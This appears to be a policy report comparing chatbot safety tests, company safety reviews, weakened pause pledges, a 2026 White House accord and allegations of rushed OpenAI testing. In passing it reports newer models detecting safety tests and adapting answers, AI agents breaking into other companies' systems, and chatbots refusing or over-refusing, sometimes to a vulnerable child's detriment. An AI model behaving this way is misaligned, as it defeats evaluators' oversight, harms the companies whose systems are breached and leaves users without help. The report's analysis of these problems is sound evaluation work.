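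The judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Those without a mental illness made the same kinds of request and received safer replies. Encouragement that suits most people can be dangerous for someone in a manic episode, so a test that uses only typical users would miss this problem.

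Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. This is fairly weak evidence of a general trend because the comparison uses only one pair of models per company, and Google's two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, belong to the same generation.

The counts in *SAFE-Teen* allow a rough check with more recent models. Without the teen-aware prompt, Grok 4.7 failed 43.4% of criteria, compared with 52.2% for Grok 4.5, so the Grok models may since have improved. Google's models barely changed without the prompt, failing 61.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 61.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. With the prompt, their failure rates fell with each release, from 43.6% to 35.5% and then 31.4%. The newer Gemini models seem to follow safety instructions better but to be no safer without them. The researchers ran the later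 Grok model and the two later Gemini models at higher reasoning settings than their predecessors, which may explain some of the improvement.

New versions aren't always safer, as Anthropic's own report of setbacks in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. But when one is safer, a slower release schedule leaves people using the less safe version for longer.

### Simulated users and AI judges

Simulated users let researchers test thousands of dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. They also seem fairly realistic. Clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, although no teenagers checked it. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians judged only 1% of 488 exchanges clearly artificial.

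However, conversations of twenty exchanges can't reproduce months of nightly talks with a companion app, and emotional dependence may take that long to develop. The researchers also chose the situations, as in OpenAI's own tests, so the failure rates are more useful for comparing chatbots than for estimating everyday harm.

AI judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but neither level of agreement is high. In SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the majority of three clinicians on 91% of 612 ratings, but most of those ratings only recorded that a criterion didn't apply. On the 58 where both the judge and the majority scored the chatbot's reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among the clinicians across all ratings was 0.55. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between an AI judge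 and an individual clinician, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians.

Individual verdicts are therefore unreliable. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of conversations, but errors that always favour the same company would not. MIRROR-Eval used a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and had six experts check the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the judge's ratings.

The top scores don't seem to come from judges favouring their own maker's models, though. In MIRROR-Eval, OpenAI's judge gave Claude the best result. In SAFE-Teen, Anthropic's judge gave the best results to GPT-6.1 Sol without the prompt and Meta's Muse Spark with it. Weilnhammer and colleagues also retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an OpenAI model as both simulated user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's in the original test.

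### Developer access and consumer apps

SAFE-Teen tested the models through APIs, the paid connections that developers use to build their own products on a model. An API normally comes without the consumer app's protections, so the results without the teen-aware prompt may make ChatGPT or Gemini look worse than the app a teenager uses. Those results are more relevant to a homework app that a small company builds on the same model without adding protections. Most companies keep their prompts for teenagers secret, so SAFE-Teen based its teen-aware prompt on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s.

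MIRROR-Eval avoided this problem by using the public apps. In both tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were safer than Gemini and Grok. Grok had lower failure rates than Gemini in the test with simulated teenagers, but more than twice Gemini's rate of sustained harm in the test of suicidal crises. The tests differed in subject, model version and type of access, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. A buyer or regulator who relied on one test could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Gemini and Grok.

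Results also depend on a chatbot's reasoning setting. Without the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 failed 40.1% of SAFE-Teen's criteria at its minimal reasoning setting and 28.9% at extra-high. More reasoning takes more computing power, so a company might offer it only to paying customers. If a minimum standard allowed companies to submit their most expensive setting for testing, the results would reveal little about the safety of the free version.

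### Refusals that are wrong or unhelpful

Tests for over-refusal use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such questions with unsafe lookalikes. The set is now saturated, meaning that models score too well on it for it to distinguish between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a collection of about 80,000 prompts. The published sample identifies refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is quick but doesn't measure whether an answer was useful.

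*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that scores both over-refusal and harmful answers. The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. It draws on four public tests, including OR-Bench, and one of the company's own that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons, and leaves sycophancy, manipulation and bias to future versions.

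Refusing a harmful request is usually right when someone wants to build a weapon, but *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) found that it can be the wrong response to a child in trouble. The researchers consulted 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Each practitioner read two or three messages from a simulated child, with two real chatbot answers to each message, and assessed whether the answers would leave the child better or worse off.

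Cha and colleagues report that some answers looked appropriate but could do harm in practice. A refusal, for example, can deter a young person already reluctant to seek help. The practitioners preferred answers that explained the risks, asked about the situation and directed the child to a trusted person. Cha and colleagues distinguish surface-level safety, which means avoiding prohibited content, from practical safety, which means making the child's situation better instead of worse. They also criticise existing child-safety tests for treating reasonable questions, such as what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, as improper.

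The practitioners saw only single messages, and their views are expert opinion, not evidence of what happened to real children. SAFE-Teen partly addresses their criticism, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide fails its criteria on checking for danger and connecting the user with help. The Safety Index doesn't measure this kind of support.

### Where a pass mark would fall

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one candidate for a performance standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical advice. The test sends the chatbot single prompts, and a group of judge models determines what share of the answers break the rules.

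All AILuminate grades except the top one, which has a fixed limit, depend on a reference system. This system combines the results of the two best-performing small models that anyone can download. MLCommons grades a chatbot as Good if it breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference system. The table shows what the grades would mean with two invented rates of rule-breaking for the reference system.

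| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% | Over 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 0.75% to 1.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A chatbot that breaks the rules in 1.6% of its answers would be graded Good in the first case and Poor in the second, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. If a law required a grade of Good, the minimum would rise whenever MLCommons adopted a better reference system. This could help the law keep up with technology, but companies would find it hard to plan for, and a legislature might not want to leave the decision to an industry body. The law could avoid both problems by setting the permitted percentage itself.

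Requiring a grade of Good on AILuminate would probably change little at the largest companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models had already earned Good or Very Good under normal use. All the models tested did worse when users tried to get around their safeguards. A minimum that most companies already meet can still remove the worst products from the market. However, AILuminate's single prompts would miss the gradual failures that SAFE-Teen and MIRROR-Eval found.

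The same answer could also pass one test and fail another. AILuminate penalizes medical advice without a disclaimer. When Claude told the 16-year-old that post-traumatic stress disorder was likely, it added that it couldn't give a formal diagnosis. The answer would probably pass AILuminate on this point, but it failed SAFE-Teen.

The Safety Index combines two very different errors, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, in a single score, which would be a problem for a regulator. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count for 70% of the score, an invented figure, and the pass mark is 85. A chatbot that refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86, so it passes even though it helps with one harmful request in five. Separate limits for the two errors would prevent this.

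SAFE-Teen covers the dangers to teenagers much better, but its results show how arbitrary a pass mark can be. With the teen-aware prompt, two of the 18 configurations would pass if the limit were 10% failures, seven if it were 20%, and 12 if it were 30%. Without the prompt, only GPT-6.1 Sol would meet the 20% limit.

Grok 4.7 failed 81 of 404 ratings, one more than the 20% limit would allow. Even if the ratings were independent, chance could move its result by about four percentage points in either direction. A regulator could halve this margin by running four times as many conversations, or it could penalise only products whose results are clearly above the limit.

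An overall limit also treats all failures as equally serious. If the 20% limit applied separately to acute dangers, medical advice and relationships with the chatbot, four configurations would pass instead of seven. Claude Opus 5.5 would fail because of its medical advice, even though it had the lowest failure rate on acute dangers. A limit close to zero would make more sense for the most serious failures, such as helping someone plan a suicide, with a looser limit for an overconfident diagnosis.

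Averages can hide even larger gaps between topics. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), models gave safe answers 95.7% of the time on misinformation but only 24.3% of the time on privacy and impersonation, which averages to 60%.

As in OpenAI's tests against attackers, the result also depends on how many attempts a user gets. The testing company Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 freely downloadable models that can carry out tasks with software tools, and ran each request five times. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The average rose to 28.8% when Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs. For the worst model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figure rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every run of every request had the same 44.2% chance of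 success, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests quite consistently and usually comply with others. A standard would have to state the number of attempts, and a determined teenager could make many more than five.

Some of these difficulties disappear if the minimum is based on existing practice instead of a score. For security, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) proposes a minimum made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Companies can hardly call such a minimum impossible to meet, but it can't be stricter than the best current practice.

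For now, AILuminate is more practical than the Safety Index for a legal minimum, because it defines specific hazards and grades chatbots separately on each. It would suit a rule against plainly harmful content, but neither general test could serve as the main standard for how chatbots treat vulnerable users. Until clinicians agree more closely on what counts as a failure, a process standard based on longer tests such as SAFE-Teen would suit that purpose better.

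### Training to the test

Once a test has legal force, companies have a strong reason to train their models on it. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that fixed sets of questions are vulnerable to this. Their simulated users write new messages each time, which makes memorising answers less useful. A company could still train its model on the same 30 types of user.

Testers can also protect a test by keeping its questions secret. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan explains that it keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. But a company that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the result was fair, which would matter a great deal if the penalty were a ban.

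Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign of this in their conversations, but they tested older models. In December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If so, a regulator would have to make its test accounts look like those of ordinary users, as well as keep its questions secret.

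## Reviews of what companies disclose and promise

Reviewers use company policies, safety documents and surveys to assess how much safety work a chatbot's developer did, who had the power to stop the release, and whether the company kept its earlier promises. A test conversation can't reveal these things because it shows only how the chatbot replies. However, the reviews depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

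### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covers nine companies, chosen mainly for the capability of their models. The institute says it aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies feel pressure to protect their reputations.

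The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it publishes its system prompts. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, along with news reports and benchmark results. The staff also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

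Seven unpaid outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains close to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

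| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

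The letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and its drop from a C+ in the previous edition may reflect very little change. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much larger, at 0.69.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But some of these changes in rank may come from changes in the Index. The Institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and one new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators.

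### What the grades measure

The current harms domain is the closest to consumer safety. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, including Stanford's HELM Safety. The others cover privacy, watermarks on AI output, protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, the company's record of safety incidents, and military use. None of the indicators measures how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation with someone in distress. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the domain probably understates the extent of harm, because self-harm and AI-associated psychosis are hard to compare across companies.

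Reviewers made up for some of this by considering lawsuits and news reports. They lowered xAI's grade because of reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children. They also considered a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Such cases are important evidence of harm, but some are still allegations. A chatbot with a billion users will also attract more lawsuits than one with a million, even if they are equally safe.

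The Index's overall grade is a poor guide for a parent choosing a chatbot because it averages six domains equally, so current harms makes up only a sixth of the score. A company with an F for current harms and an A in everything else could score 3.33, a B+, which is better than any company has achieved.

In the other domains, companies mostly earn credit for having good procedures and describing them publicly. The Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A late or missing system card can lower a company's grade even if the company ran all the tests. Not publishing results is still some evidence of a problem, because a company with good results usually has a reason to publish them.

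A good written policy doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Meta shared details of a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company, and for other efforts to suppress dissent. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. These policies matter for studying release pressure because staff are often the only people who know whether managers cut a test short.

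Outside testing could make company documents more trustworthy, but reviewers found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. Developers pay some outside testers, and others reveal little about whether they are free to publish their findings. OpenAI told the Institute that external testing had finished only after broad use inside the company. That timing may protect the public, but it leaves the risks of internal use largely untested.

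### Whether the Institute's views affect the ranking

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Some indicators reflect these views. Companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and for how they engage with AI safety laws. A company could oppose both the ban and a particular law and still sell a very safe chatbot.

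These views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. The panel's outlook should matter most in the existential safety domain, where no company got more than a D+. But removing that domain could change the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. Outsiders can't run a similar check on individual reviewers, because the Institute keeps their grades confidential.

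Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that let customers download their models, and told Axios that businesses can add the safety controls that suit their own use. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on the safeguards of other companies' products. It is much weaker for chatbots that a developer runs itself, and it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. Customers who add their own controls also need to know how the model behaves without them.

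### Counting words and questioning chatbots

In a smaller study, *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) tried to directly compare what OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek say with what they do. They read the companies' websites and searched technical reports for terms such as "safety", "fair" and "human rights". They then asked each company's chatbot how its developer had trained it to respect user rights, promote democratic values and treat people fairly.

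None of the four websites explained how the company's principles had shaped its chatbot or named the people accountable when something went wrong. This is the study's most useful finding for regulation, because a law could easily require companies to publish both. In the technical reports of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, Aaronson and Moreno found 391 relevant terms among 97,854 words, or about 0.4%. Nearly half of these were forms of "safe", and "human rights" never appeared. They concluded that none of the companies had made responsible AI a priority.

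The word count is weak evidence for that conclusion. The search counted "responsiveness" as a form of "responsible" and "account" as a form of "accountability", and a careful description of a self-harm test might contain few of the search terms. The researchers also questioned a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, but the report they searched was about an earlier model, GPT-4.

The chatbots' answers are even less reliable as evidence of company practice. A chatbot can produce a convincing account of its own training without any record of it. For example, ChatGPT attributed its limits on voting information to feedback from election integrity groups, a claim only OpenAI could confirm. The researchers acknowledged that chatbots merely predict likely words, but argued that the answers still reflect training priorities.

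The comparison is stronger on privacy because it includes evidence from outside the chatbot conversations. All four chatbots described training that protected privacy, but news reports showed that private conversations with ChatGPT and Grok had become searchable through ordinary search engines.

### Comparing the reviews with chatbot tests

The Index would be more useful for judging consumer products if companies with better grades also had safer chatbots. Seven of its nine companies made models that appear in the earlier table of SAFE-Teen results, which allows a rough comparison. The correlation between the Index ranking and the models' results is 0.46 without the teen-aware prompt and 0.43 with it, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Companies with better grades therefore tended to have safer models, but with only seven companies this could easily be chance.

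Google accounts for much of the mismatch. It came third in the Index, but Gemini 4 Argon had the highest failure rate of the seven models both with and without the prompt. Aaronson and Moreno had also judged Google the most committed of the four companies they reviewed, largely because it used more responsible-AI language. Both reviews came out before Gemini 4 Argon was tested, and SAFE-Teen tested the model without the protections in Google's own app. Even so, the two favourable reviews of Google's documents would have been a poor guide to how this model responded to simulated teenagers.

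Meta shows the opposite pattern. It received a D- for current harms in the Index, but its Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest failure rate of any SAFE-Teen configuration with the teen-aware prompt. Both results could be accurate, because the Index took into account Meta's past conduct, including incidents with sexual companion chatbots, while SAFE-Teen measured whether a newer model could follow good safety instructions. Meta's users benefit from that ability only if Meta puts similar instructions in its apps.

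The Index agrees better with the Singapore-led test of suicidal crises, which ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same order. A random ordering of four companies would match the Index one time in 24. But the Index doesn't cover Character.AI or Replika, whose products were among the worst in that test.

These comparisons suggest that a regulator could use document reviews to check whether a company has someone in charge of safety and a process for stopping a release. It would still need conversation tests to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough to offer to teenagers.

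### How promises to pause became weaker

Company documents are better evidence of what companies have promised, because reviewers can compare one version with the next. Many of the most important promises are in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company will look for and describe what it will do if it finds them. Five of the nine companies in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published one.

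According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their AI approached certain danger limits. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind effectively dropped the commitments to pause that were in earlier versions of its framework.

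OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It does not require the company to do so.

Companies that give a reason for these changes mainly argue that if one company stops while the others continue, it falls behind its competitors and the dangerous technology may arrive anyway. Economic theory gives this argument some support. Slowing down alone achieved less than a common rule in Gan's model, and it cost the careful company money in the two-firm example. A company might therefore sincerely want a pause and still refuse to pause first.

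Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

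A condition based on competitors' behavior can cause weak safeguards to spread. If one company releases a risky system with weak safeguards, a second can use this as a reason to relax its own, and a third with a similar clause then has two examples to cite. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, but together they let the least careful company influence everyone's safeguards. A legal minimum would limit this effect, provided that it covered the same risks and applied to the first company.

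The reviewers reached a similar conclusion and warned of a race to the bottom. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe". The changes to the frameworks show that companies want the freedom to continue when competitors do, but not that any company has decided to release a particular system it knows to be unsafe.

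Companies can also act more cautiously than their written promises require. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. A weaker pledge makes such decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

Even the original promises were hard to enforce. Most frameworks lack numerical limits, so it is often unclear what test result would require a company to act. Reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind had not made clear who could stop a release without its executives' approval. xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release.

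All of this is fairly good evidence that competition affects what companies promise, but it isn't direct evidence that competition shortens the testing of consumer chatbots, because the pledges mostly concern catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted attacks. A company could keep every promise in its framework and still release a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence.

### The White House accord

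Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, made new promises in an agreement they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The agreement is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the White House also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

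The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Under the accord, these steps could later become law.

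It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Create a team inside the company that checks how safe its models are |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
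| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

The accord mostly sets standards for process, and Stan stresses that all the pledges remain voluntary. Each company has its own "minimum internal standards", and the published commitments don't set a common level for them, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

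Outside auditors could still be a real improvement, since the Index found so little independent review. How much they help will depend on whether they can see internal test records, whether they can publish criticism, and whether the company that pays them can easily replace them. An audit that only confirms that a company followed its own rules would provide little evidence of whether those rules were strict enough.

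The accord followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and its main specific concern is preventing more such break-ins. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord has little to do with harm to chatbot users, and none of the five commitments with a deadline mentions children, self-harm, sexual content or emotional dependence.

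An auditor could interpret the accord more broadly. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A chatbot that helps a user plan a suicide against its developer's rules is not working as intended, so an audit could cover that failure. But this test would not cover a chatbot designed to form romantic attachments with lonely users. The makers of specialised companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI haven't signed the accord in any case.

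Opinions differ on whether self-regulation is a sensible start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governance unanswered. Trump argued that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models, which resembles Shavell's point that companies usually know more about their products than regulators do. Companies' greater knowledge is a reason to involve them in writing the rules, but a weak reason to leave enforcement to them, especially now that they have agreed to let outside auditors in.

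Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when safety conflicts with speed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that reducing harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord does little to change the incentives in that race because it states no penalty for missing a deadline. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and said it wouldn't be the only thing the companies did.

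Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. The commission is connected to the accord through its chairman, who helps lead the AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. It might also use its existing powers over deceptive claims if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls.

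## Insider accounts and court filings about shortened testing

Current and former OpenAI staff have said they felt rushed during some launches, and ten US states sued the company between June and November 2026. The staff accounts and the states' complaints are more direct evidence than company policies about whether competition shortens testing, but many of the staff spoke anonymously, and the states' lawyers wrote the complaints to win their cases.

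### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and audio, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had fitted the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff felt pressure to rush a new test procedure to meet a date set by company leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

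The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies often plan events for dates they may have to change. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected the model to pass, but it doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, gave the newspaper a more favourable account, also anonymously. In the Sun Journal's version, this person confirmed that the tests were completed in one week and said this was enough time, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* adds that the team had prepared with "dry runs" and that the team member didn't think it had skimped on the tests. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that the team was still rethinking its approach, which the team member called "just not the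 best way to do it".

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. In a statement on its safety practices that May, OpenAI said it built safety measures into development from the start. If so, the final week was only part of the safety work on GPT-4o.

Both accounts could be true. A team that has already prepared its questions and scoring may be able to run all its tests on a new model within a week. It would still have little time to investigate a surprising answer, ask for a change to the model, and test it again.

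Two years later, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) made more serious allegations. It alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google would release a new model that spring, and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's. It also alleges that safety staff demanded more time and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled them. If Florida proved this, it would be very strong evidence that competition led OpenAI to cut testing.

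For now, these allegations are weakly supported. The launch dates are public, but the state gives no source for its claims about why OpenAI chose its date or about Altman's decision. Apart from the defendants' public statements, it makes all its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has no first-hand knowledge. The state also quotes the preparedness team member's admission that testing was "squeezed" but omits the same person's view that a week was enough, which appears in the Futurism article the state cites for the remark about the party.

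| Claim about GPT-4o | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The launch was stressful for staff | OpenAI's spokesperson | Conceded |
| The tests took one week and the timing was "squeezed" | Anonymous preparedness team member | Conceded, but not by a named official |
| OpenAI sent party invitations before testing | Anonymous sources | Alleged |
| One week was too short | Anonymous sources and Florida | Disputed by the preparedness team member |
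| OpenAI moved the launch to beat Google | Florida | Alleged |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Florida | Alleged |

Florida links the rushed launch to harm that several people, including Adam Raine, suffered after using GPT-4o. This link is doubtful, because the tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were for catastrophic risks. The company didn't create its test sets for emotional reliance and mental health until October 2025, so a few more weeks of the same tests in 2024 would probably not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI also kept changing GPT-4o after launch, and has acknowledged that it had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy when it issued the April 2025 update.

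The GPT-4o launch is therefore fairly good evidence that a launch date put pressure on safety testers, but poor evidence that this pressure caused the harm to these users. The harm may be due more to testing for the wrong dangers than to testing too briefly.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time for testing its newest models. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People involved in the work said that the tests had become less thorough, that they didn't have enough resources, and that OpenAI had cut testing time to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

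One person who knew about the o3 tests called the hurry "reckless", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This person thought that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and that the company now wanted to release models faster because demand was growing.

Another source said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is accurate, a test lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

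Testers could be much less likely to find a danger if they have less time. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding a particular danger within 60 days, and the same chance of finding it on each day until they do. Their chance of finding it within seven days is then 1 − 0.5^(7/60), or about 8%. To have a 50% chance in seven days, they would have to work between eight and nine times as fast.

OpenAI replied that it does work faster and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up tests for known dangers, but it helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for, as may have been the case with GPT-4. It also doesn't explain why the testers said their work had become less thorough, although testers in any industry may want more time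 than they get.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. By 2025, OpenAI had tested several powerful models and had a much better idea of where such models might fail. A fairer comparison would be between the number of serious faults testers found in each model before its release and the number they found only afterward.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI seemed to have neglected to fine-tune its newer models when testing how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning means training a model further, in this case on specialised data, before measuring its abilities. Without this step, testers may underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Fine-tuning requires custom data and often outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini included a result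 for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but not of any newer model.

OpenAI responded that no standard required fine-tuning, that it followed best practice, and that it was open about its methods. That was a fair answer to the charge of breaking a rule, but the lack of a standard is also a reason to create one. A process standard could require companies to fine-tune each major new model before release or explain publicly why they hadn't.

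The last complaint was about testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that developers are still working on. A former technical employee called relying on these tests bad practice because the public gets a version that nobody has tested. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If they are, and the tests are largely automated, the company should be able to repeat some of them on the final version and publish both sets of results with little effort.

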